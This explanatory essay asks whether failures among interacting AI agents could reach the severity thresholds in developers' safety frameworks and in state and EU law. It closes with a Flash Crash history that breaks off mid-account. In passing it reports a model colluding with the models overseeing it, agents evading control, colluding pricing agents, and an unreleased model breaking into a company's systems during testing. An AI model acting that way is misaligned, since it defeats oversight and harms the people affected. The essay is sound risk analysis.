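# Could interacting AI agents cause harm as severe as developers' safety frameworks target?

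## What counts as a catastrophe in AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out which severe risks it assesses and what it does about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish one, and California has required the largest developers to do so since January 2026. Each framework needs a severity threshold, which is the amount of harm, in deaths, money or disruption, above which a risk counts as severe or catastrophic.

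Most of the dangers in these frameworks come from a single model that helps someone build a weapon, breaks into a computer system, or escapes its developer's control. But AI systems increasingly work alongside other AI systems, and some failures arise only when they interact. People disagree about whether those failures could be as severe as the ones the frameworks target, and part of the disagreement is about where the thresholds lie.

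### Agents, and what can go wrong between them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or other tools with little step-by-step human direction. An example is a system that reads an inbox, decides which messages need an answer, sends the replies and books a flight. A chatbot that drafts an email on request is much less of an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the boundary is blurry and tends to reserve the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

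Interaction risk is the risk of harm from how several agents affect one another, which may not appear when each is tested alone. Hammond and colleagues call it multi-agent risk. A small case from 2011 shows the mechanism, though the programs were far too simple to be AI agents in today's sense. Two booksellers on Amazon were selling the same out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's software set its price at 0.998 times the rival's, and the other's set its price at 1.27 times the rival's. Each rule was reasonable on its own, and testing either program against a competitor with a fixed price would not have revealed the problem. Together, the rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round, so it doubled roughly every three rounds. The biologist Michael Eisen watched it pass $23 million before somebody noticed.

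Hammond and colleagues sort such failures into three types. The examples here are illustrations, not incidents.

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Two dispatch agents for neighbouring ambulance districts send every vehicle to the same crash.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. Irrigation agents on adjoining farms pump a shared aquifer dry, since neither farm gains by holding back alone.
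- Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. Pricing agents at rival petrol stations learn to keep prices high without any instruction to do so.

They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. One is a feedback loop between agents that keep adapting to each other, as in the textbook story. Another is network structure, since a small change in which agents are connected can shift the behaviour of the whole system.

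The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, announced the report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. The foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged. But it said groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders, while developers still built and tested their systems in isolation.

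### Where developers set the bar

A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI uses this figure to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Staff look for capabilities that could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, and check the risk against further criteria, such as whether it can be measured. If a capability meets the criteria, OpenAI tracks it and sets thresholds based on what a model can do, not on how much harm has occurred. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches the "High" level once it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and it then needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical"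 level, it also needs them during development. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's framework does not apply these procedures to harms below its severity threshold. Such harms may still get attention, since OpenAI's wider safety work covers many of them, but they do not affect whether a model can be released under this framework. The framework mentions interaction between models in at least one place. OpenAI studies, but does not yet track, the ability to undermine safeguards, and one of its examples is a model that colludes with the models overseeing it.

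The framework's wording may change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of the text dates from December 2023, according to Constantin (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, opens by reporting that Astra, a model then in preparation, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

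OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to its April 2025 framework by early December 2026. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it described work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a training run is safe enough to continue. This work may or may not become part of the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still assesses preparedness in the same three areas, and the passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* still rates models as High or Critical. So, as far as an outsider can tell, the April 2025 definition of severe harm is still in force.

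OpenAI sets a second, much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures come from Californian law, and OpenAI wrote the document to show that it complies with that law and with European rules. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

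Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, sets no numerical threshold for a catastrophe. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons gives some indication of scale, since its benchmark is an event with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which means deaths in the millions. Destabilization is a looser criterion and probably fits interaction risk better, because a financial system or a power supply can fail without any single model doing anything dramatic. It is unclear how much destabilization would be enough.

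Google DeepMind also sets no numerical threshold for severe harm. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could add to expected harm on a severe scale, but it leaves what counts as severe to judgement.

### What legislators chose

The California Legislature was more exact in *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It follows a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries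 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

New York's legislature followed in June 2025 by passing the RAISE Act. That version set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, defines systemic risk without specifying a number of deaths or an amount of money.

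| Document | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not a condition |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No number | No number | Not a condition |
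| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No number | No number | Not a condition |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text, before amendment) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | Not a condition |
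| European Union, Code of Practice (2025) | No number | No number | Not a condition |

If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold for financial damage is at least 200 times California's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, its threshold in lives is at least 40 times California's. The US National Hurricane Center estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage, which is less than the $200 billion figure.

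Many imaginable disasters fall between California's threshold and OpenAI's. A chemical release that killed 400 people would reach eight times California's threshold but only a fifth of OpenAI's. A software failure that destroyed $20 billion of property and hurt nobody would be a catastrophe by California's definition, but under the Preparedness Framework it would be one of the lesser harms that OpenAI leaves to its other safety work.

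An interaction failure could meet OpenAI's threshold for catastrophe but not California's, even though California's is lower. If freight and payment systems stopped working for a month, the economy could lose $250 billion of output without any property being destroyed or money being taken. That is economic damage on the scale OpenAI describes. But California counts damage to property or loss of property, and output that was never produced is arguably neither.

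### California's definition, read closely

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model must be doing something on a short list:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
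- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI uses almost the same words for the category it calls loss of control.

The single-incident requirement means that the harm must come from one event. The act doesn't define "single incident", which matters a good deal for failures that spread. If one faulty agent brings down a second and the second a third, over three days and four states, a court could plausibly treat the whole chain as one incident because it had one beginning. The term is much harder to apply to diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people, places or years that no one event crosses the threshold. For example, if agents at each of 2,000 companies made mistakes costing $1 million, the total would be $2 billion, twice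 the statutory figure, but no single incident would account for it.

The act defines property as tangible or intangible, so the limit to property probably doesn't exclude data or money in an account. It is less clear whether a fall in the market value of shares would count, and this becomes important once agents manage people's savings.

The list of conduct is probably the hardest part of the definition for an interaction failure to meet. If two hospital agents with the same goal miscoordinate, each assuming the other has ordered a drug, and 60 patients die, neither agent has done anything like murder, which requires malice, and manslaughter is not on the list. Collusion to fix prices is a crime, but it is not one of the four crimes in the definition, and overcharging customers is not ordinarily theft. Conflict is more likely to qualify. An agent that sabotages a rival agent's software may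 well be carrying out a cyberattack, and one that threatens damage unless it gets its way comes close to extortion. A group of agents that jointly escaped human supervision would also qualify, under evasion of control. But the simplest kind of interaction failure, in which every agent does its ordinary task and the combined result is a disaster, falls outside the definition regardless of the death toll.

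The definition excludes risk from information that a model provides if people can get substantially the same information from a source other than another such model. This has little bearing on agents. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion seems to cover AI systems that lawfully advise the American armed forces in a crisis, but not those advising another state.

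The remaining exclusion is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. For any one developer, other companies' agents are other software. If agents from a dozen companies each add a little to a collapse, every developer can argue that its own share was immaterial, and if all of them are right, no model counts as a material contributor. But if the collapse would not have happened without a given model, that model's contribution looks material even if it was small. The text does not settle which reading is right.

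Another gap is that only large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. Interaction risk makes this concern more pressing because many mediocre agents can produce a feedback loop as well as a few highly capable ones can, and the bookselling programs produced one with a single multiplication each.

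Developers can still assess more than the law requires, because the legal definition sets only a minimum. OpenAI defines its own category as one that "includes" the statutory risks.

### The European alternative

The EU's approach leaves more room for risks from interacting agents. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on those models. The Code of Practice lists further characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic but aren't required. These include the potential to trigger chain reactions or other systemic risks, to cause lasting changes that would be extraordinarily difficult or impossible to undo, and to cause harm faster than people can respond.

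These are roughly the features that would make an interaction failure dangerous. The Code also lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that developers should consider when they look for sources of systemic risk. Hammond and colleagues identify the same three types of failure.

The Code's mandatory list is narrower. Every developer that signs must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each developer also identifies any other systemic risks its models might pose, so it has considerable discretion over whether to include interaction between agents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the public summary of its safety policy under the Code, currently covers only the four mandatory risks.

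## The argument for leaving interaction risks out

No AI developer appears to have published a case for leaving interaction risk out of its safety framework. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained how they choose the risks they include, and their criteria supply most of the parts. The argument here is a reconstruction from those criteria, and neither company has made it in this form:

1. A safety framework works only if it concentrates on a few severe risks.
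2. A risk belongs among those few only if the harm would be severe, hard to undo, and well enough understood to test for.
3. Every realistic interaction failure is diffuse, recoverable or speculative.
4. So developers are right to leave interaction failures out.

One reason to concentrate on a few risks is that staff time is limited. For each risk in a framework, a developer has to write a threat model (an account of how the harm would come about), build tests, run them on new models, and hold back a release if the safeguards are too weak. Few people can do this work well. In an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says it prefers extra focus on a few risks to "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that safeguards built for one risk often partly carry over to others. A long list also makes it easier to look diligent, because a developer with 40 risks to report on could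 do well on the 35 easy ones and make the other five hard to notice.

The obvious drawback of working from a list is that developers neglect whatever isn't on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' safety documents at length, raises this problem in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause catastrophic damage, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and argues that each is unlikely or under control. Mowshowitz replies that a good result on eight known dangers is little evidence about unknown ones if staff designed the defences with those eight in mind. None of the eight pathways is a failure among agents that are each doing ordinary work.

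### Diffuse, recoverable or speculative

A diffuse failure never causes catastrophic harm in a single day. If agents that negotiate rents with one another left 30 million tenants paying $15 a month too much, the tenants would lose $5.4 billion a year in total, but each would lose $180. Competition authorities exist to deal with harm like this, and they don't need to act quickly.

Other failures are sudden but, unlike a pandemic, can be shut off and reversed. Two airlines' rebooking agents might cancel each other's reservations all morning, until somebody switches them off and restores the bookings from a backup.

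One argument for leaving interaction risks out is that they are speculative. A concentrated, irreversible failure is easy to imagine, but nobody has seen one happen between AI agents, so nobody knows how likely it is or which test would have predicted it.

Most interaction failures on record were small or short, so a defender of the argument can call them diffuse or recoverable, and can call anything bigger speculative. Together, these objections can be used against almost any example, but that doesn't make them wrong.

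However, the same arguments would also count against including biological weapons. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and a pandemic started with AI's help is so far hypothetical. Anthropic calls its threat model for novel chemical and biological weapons "inherently uncertain" but keeps it on the list. OpenAI notes that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. So a speculative risk can still belong in a framework. The objection is stronger as a comparison. Biologists can name the dangerous pathogens and the laboratory steps that a model might make easier, while researchers on interaction risk can't name anything as specific.

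### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It credits these criteria partly to Meta's Frontier AI Framework. OpenAI applies them to what a model can do, so seeing how they fit a failure among several agents requires a concrete case.

Suppose that most American pharmacies restock insulin through AI purchasing agents, and a factory fire cuts supply by 5%. Each agent sensibly orders a little extra. The wholesalers' agents ration in proportion to order size, so the pharmacy agents that receive less order more. Within days, some pharmacies hold four months of stock and others have none. Without insulin, people with type 1 diabetes can die within weeks, sometimes days.

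A risk is plausible, in OpenAI's sense, if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. The insulin shortage has such a pathway, and most of its steps resemble things people have done in past shortages. This is a low standard, and I think interaction risk easily meets it.

Measurability is much harder to establish. OpenAI needs capability tests whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. But the size of the insulin shortage depends on how many pharmacies use agents, who built those agents, how wholesalers ration, and how fast everyone reorders. OpenAI could test a model's skill at purchasing and learn almost nothing about these factors. It would learn more by simulating a market with a thousand copies of the model, but the simulation would lack rival developers' agents and probably the wholesalers' real rules.

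Another mismatch is that OpenAI's thresholds are based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous, which may be false for interaction failures. A more capable purchasing agent might hold back because it foresees the shortage, or order sooner because it foresees that the others won't hold back.

OpenAI's severity criterion requires a plausible threat model in which the harm reaches the threshold, but not a precedent. About two million Americans have type 1 diabetes. If one in a thousand of them died in an insulin shortage, the toll would be around 2,000, enough to count as thousands of deaths. Whether a shortage could get that bad before someone intervened is a factual question about pharmacies and regulators that the criteria can't settle.

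A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the outcome as described, at that scale or cost or by that kind of actor, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. Shoppers hoarded toilet paper in 2020 without AI, so hoarding in a shortage isn't new. A national shortage that develops in two days, before the regulator first meets, might be. The answer depends on how much detail "as described" includes, and a determined advocate could probably argue it either way. The wording also fits misuse better than accidents, because OpenAI mentions a "threat actor" and the insulin shortage has none.

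The criterion closest to the recoverability objection is OpenAI's, which requires either that people feel the severe harms immediately once the outcome occurs or that the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A sudden failure could therefore qualify even if people repaired most of the damage afterwards. Recovery still matters because it reduces the total harm and may keep a failure below the severity threshold, as it did in the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices plunged and largely rebounded the same afternoon. In the insulin case, a government could order pharmacies to share their stock, and most patients would be fine, but the order would not help anyone who had already died.

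### When a risk can't yet be measured

Measurability is clearly the criterion that interaction risk meets least well, but a risk can be severe even if nobody has a test for it. OpenAI allows for this with a second tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Some are there because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they would weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. The tier includes help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and low severity is very unlikely to be the reason OpenAI put it there.

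For these categories, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, working on measurement and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. It can also move a category to the tracked list. The criteria may well justify not tracking interaction risk, but they don't justify leaving it out altogether, because OpenAI already has these categories for severe risks that it can't yet measure.

Measurement may also be more feasible than it looks, because a developer can sometimes measure a proxy. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. As a fairly rough proxy for the danger, it sets the lower threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

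For the insulin agents, a natural proxy is how strongly each one reacts to the others. If an agent raises its orders by *g*% when everyone else's rise by 1%, its gain is *g*. An initial rise of 5% leads to a further rise of 5*g*%, then 5*g*²%, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total rise is 5/(1 − *g*)%. With a gain of 0.5, orders end up 10% higher, which a wholesaler could probably absorb. With a gain of 0.9, they end up 50% higher. With a gain of 1 or more, orders keep growing until something outside the loop stops them.

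A developer could estimate this number for its own model in an afternoon. The estimate wouldn't give the death toll, and real agents would react to prices and news as well as to orders. But a change from 0.5 to 0.9 between two versions of a model would still be useful to know.

### How Anthropic chooses its threat models

Anthropic's criteria leave more to judgement. In the February report, Anthropic looks for scenarios that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI plays a clear role beyond that of other technologies and background conditions. A scenario also has to hold up when compared with history. Anthropic then considers other factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others and whether early warning signs are hard to get.

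AI's contribution to a failure is hard to measure when the failure has other causes. In the insulin case, the fire and the habit of hoarding also play a part, so AI's contribution is only the difference between this shortage and the one human purchasing clerks would have produced. Nobody can observe that difference directly, but a developer could estimate it by running the simulated market twice, once with agents and once with ordering patterns from past shortages. If the two shortages were similar, Anthropic would have good reason to leave the case to others.

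The strongest argument for leaving interaction risks out is probably historical. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Automated systems have interacted for decades, and most of their failures have been closer in severity to pricing algorithms listing a biology textbook for $23 million than to a catastrophe.

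There are at least two reasons to doubt that record. First, past failures often stayed small because someone noticed them in time, and agents that reorder every few minutes leave less time to notice. Second, a thousand copies of one model may all react to a rumour the same way in the same minute, whereas differences among a thousand purchasing clerks damp a panic, because some are on holiday, some distrust the rumour and some are slow.

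Recovery might also be easier with agents than with clerks, because a developer can switch off every copy of an agent at once. So speed and scale are reasons to distrust the historical comparison, but they don't show that the risk is high.

The record for AI agents themselves is too short to be much evidence either way. Companies have used them widely for perhaps three years. If a severe interaction failure happened once every 30 years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years would be e^(−3/30), or about 90%. Three years without one would therefore be likely whether the risk is serious or negligible.

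Anthropic considers prevention more appropriate when warning signs are hard to get and act on. Interaction failures should produce plenty of small incidents first, which favours waiting and learning from them. But these incidents may be a poor guide if the system behaves differently as agents spread. While a fifth of pharmacies use purchasing agents, the slower ordering of the rest leaves slack in the system. At four fifths, that slack may be gone, and the earlier incidents might not have revealed the tipping point.

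### What changed by August, and the case of cyber risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists five changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report. They concern two capability thresholds, the dates each report covers, redactions, and governance. None changes how Anthropic chooses threat models.

The scope of one threat model seems to have narrowed. In February, Anthropic's account of sabotage allowed for models that raise the risk of catastrophe through "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. By August, the heading had become misalignment in high-stakes settings, and according to Mowshowitz, the scenario explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Interaction failures are often honest mistakes, or not mistakes by any single agent, so the August wording appears to exclude failures that the February wording could have covered.

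Cyber risk is the closest precedent for a serious risk that Anthropic leaves off its main list. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its references to cyber operations. Earlier versions never made cyber a formal category, but they named it as a capability under active assessment. Anthropic gave no explanation in the new policy, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see such risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

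Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report still leaves cyber out of the core threat models, and guesses that Anthropic considers it "insufficiently catastrophic on its own" (Mowshowitz's words). If that guess is right, the case for including interaction risks would be hard to make, because there is far more evidence of harm from cyberattacks than from interactions between AI agents.

Yet Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Interaction failures could also be evidence about risks that safety frameworks already cover.

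OpenAI, meanwhile, does track cybersecurity. Two developers with broadly similar criteria have reached opposite conclusions about the same risk. This suggests to me that the criteria alone don't determine much, and that developers leave out interaction risk at least as much by judgement as by rule.

### An invented comparison of expected damage

Anthropic's main criterion is high damage combined with high likelihood. This is close to what it calls expected damages, which it defines as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all potential harms. It sometimes makes rough estimates and otherwise reasons informally. The figures in this table are invented, and only their proportions matter.

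| Invented risk | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agents issue refunds in error | 90% | $200 million | $180 million |
| Freight agents interact badly and halt trade for weeks | 0.5% | $300 billion | $1.5 billion |
| An AI-assisted pandemic | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion |

The freight failure would probably never happen in the working life of anyone at the company, while the refund errors happen nearly every year. But the expected harm from the freight failure is more than eight times as large, and it would still be larger if the chance of failure were as low as one in 1,600 per year. The absence of incidents is therefore a weak reason to ignore a very large harm.

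The example also shows how the objections affect the ranking. If the freight companies recovered 90% of the loss by shipping late what they couldn't ship on time, the damage would fall to $30 billion and the expected damage to $150 million, which is less than the refunds. Recoverability can therefore reverse the ranking even if the probability stays the same. The objection about speculation applies to the 0.5% probability. If the plausible range is one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected damage could be anywhere from $30 million to $3 billion, and a ranking that depends on it is of little use.

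Even at $1.5 billion, the freight failure does far less harm than the pandemic. A defender of the frameworks can accept everything in the table and still leave freight out, since the premise was that developers should focus on the few worst risks.

But a developer should care about how much damage its next hour of work would prevent. Suppose a small team could cut the pandemic risk by a further 1%, since many people already work on it, or the freight risk by 10%, since nobody does. The pandemic work would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, and the freight work $150 million. These numbers are invented, like the others, but neglected problems often have easy first steps.

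Interaction failures can also cause harm by making another catastrophe more likely. Anthropic already reasons this way about sabotage, treating a model that raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half as a threat about half as bad as the catastrophe itself. Suppose two companies use agents to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and each agent passes doubtful orders because it assumes the other will check them. If this raised the chance of the pandemic by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11%, it would add $500 million a year in expected damage. Nobody would classify the resulting disaster as an interaction risk, and a framework that covered only biological capabilities might miss the cause.

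### Leaving it to resilience and regulators

Even if an interaction failure would be severe, preventing it might be the responsibility of someone other than the model's developer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They also argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model lacks the context to distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraud.

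Their point about downstream defences concerns misuse, but it may apply even better to interaction failures. In the insulin case, wholesalers could cap each pharmacy's orders at 110% of its usual amount, and the government could hold an emergency stock. Both measures would work against hoarding by any company's agents or by people, whereas the developer sees only its own customers' agents and has no authority over the wholesalers. Neither measure requires anyone to have predicted the failure, so both are sensible responses to risks too speculative to test for.

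Rules aimed at developers would also miss many of the participants, as California's law does. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with California's law. A medicines regulator, by contrast, could bind every pharmacy in the country, regardless of who built the pharmacies' agents.

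I find this the most persuasive part of the case. It gives regulators a reason to act, but it only partly justifies developers in not acting. Regulators mostly work sector by sector, but a model used for insulin may also be ordering fuel and booking trucks. Developers also accept some responsibility for what happens beyond their own products. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says that what matters for society is the risk to the whole ecosystem, and it commits to stating when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

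Developers also have information that regulators lack. A medicines regulator may not know that 60% of the country's purchasing agents run on the same model, or that an update last week made them quicker to stockpile. The developer can learn both from its own records and tests, and can change how every copy of the model responds. A regulator could ask for that information, but a company that has never assessed interaction risk is unlikely to have collected it.

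## The 2010 Flash Crash and its recovery

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by more than 5% in about five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The Flash Crash is probably the best-documented case of automated systems interacting badly on a large scale. It is also the strongest real-world evidence that such failures are recoverable. Like the booksellers' pricing software, the programs involved were much simpler than today's AI agents.

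The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Their staffs published a joint report that September. Most of the timings here come from the report's summary, as reproduced in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Before the crash, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

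At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The staff report did not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The company set its program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Less than a year earlier, it had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes for all 75,000 this time.

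High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and resell within seconds and avoid holding much, probably bought some of the first contracts. These firms built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. With few other buyers left, their programs traded rapidly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and the remaining offers to buy came to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

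At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause starts automatically when further trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops below a chosen level. Traders could still place and cancel orders, and by the time trading resumed there were more buyers and fewer sellers. The price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the plunge.

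For many individual shares, the worst came after the pause. Trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, described the SEC's interviews with these firms in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). Firms said they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault, and many decided it was safer not to trade. Some sell orders could then be matched only with "stub quotes", absurdly low bids that dealers had posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

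Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The Dow finished 3.2% below the previous day's close, after being down about 9% at its lowest point.

### How selling led to more selling

Selling in proportion to volume is usually sensible because a busy market normally has plenty of buyers, but it goes wrong if the selling itself creates the volume.

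Suppose, with invented numbers, that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If each contract it sells changes hands only once, total volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 a minute. If fast traders instead pass each contract around so that it changes hands eight times, the 900 contracts the program sells in the first minute produce 7,200 trades, and total volume rises to 17,200. The program then sells 1,548 in the next minute, about 2,015 in the one after, and eventually more than 3,200 a minute, even though no new buyers have arrived.

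The gain of this loop, as defined for the insulin agents, is 0.09 × 8, or 0.72, so the selling levels off. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the gain would be 1.08, and sales would keep growing until the program ran out of contracts or something stopped it.

The real program probably could not have done so much damage without a weak market. It kept selling until 2:51 p.m. and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. Its whole order was less than 2% of that day's trading in the E-mini.

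### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records, unavailable to most researchers, that showed which account was on each side of every E-mini trade. The records covered more than 15,000 accounts over four days, ending with the day of the crash. Based on behaviour over the first three days, the researchers classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which bought and sold constantly but held little. They measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price, and tested whether the pattern changed during the decline.

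Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the fast traders' behaviour on 6 May. Together, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on that day or before, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. The slower intermediaries, which the researchers call market makers, did change their behaviour, and some stopped trading.

This is good evidence against the idea that fast traders started the crash by suddenly changing how they traded, but weaker evidence that they did no harm. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in their behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues also confirm that fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further, whereas the market makers held theirs until after the pause. Even on ordinary days, the fast traders tended to sell just before a price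 fell, taking the remaining bids ahead of slower traders. Berman reached a similar view of the share market, where fast traders didn't seem to have caused the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

So the fast traders probably amplified the fall without doing anything unusual. That matters for testing AI agents, because a developer who had compared how these programs behaved on 6 May and earlier that week might have found nothing wrong.

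### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, of helping to create the conditions for the crash. Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost none of them led to a trade. The orders were meant to make other traders expect heavy selling, an illegal practice called spoofing.

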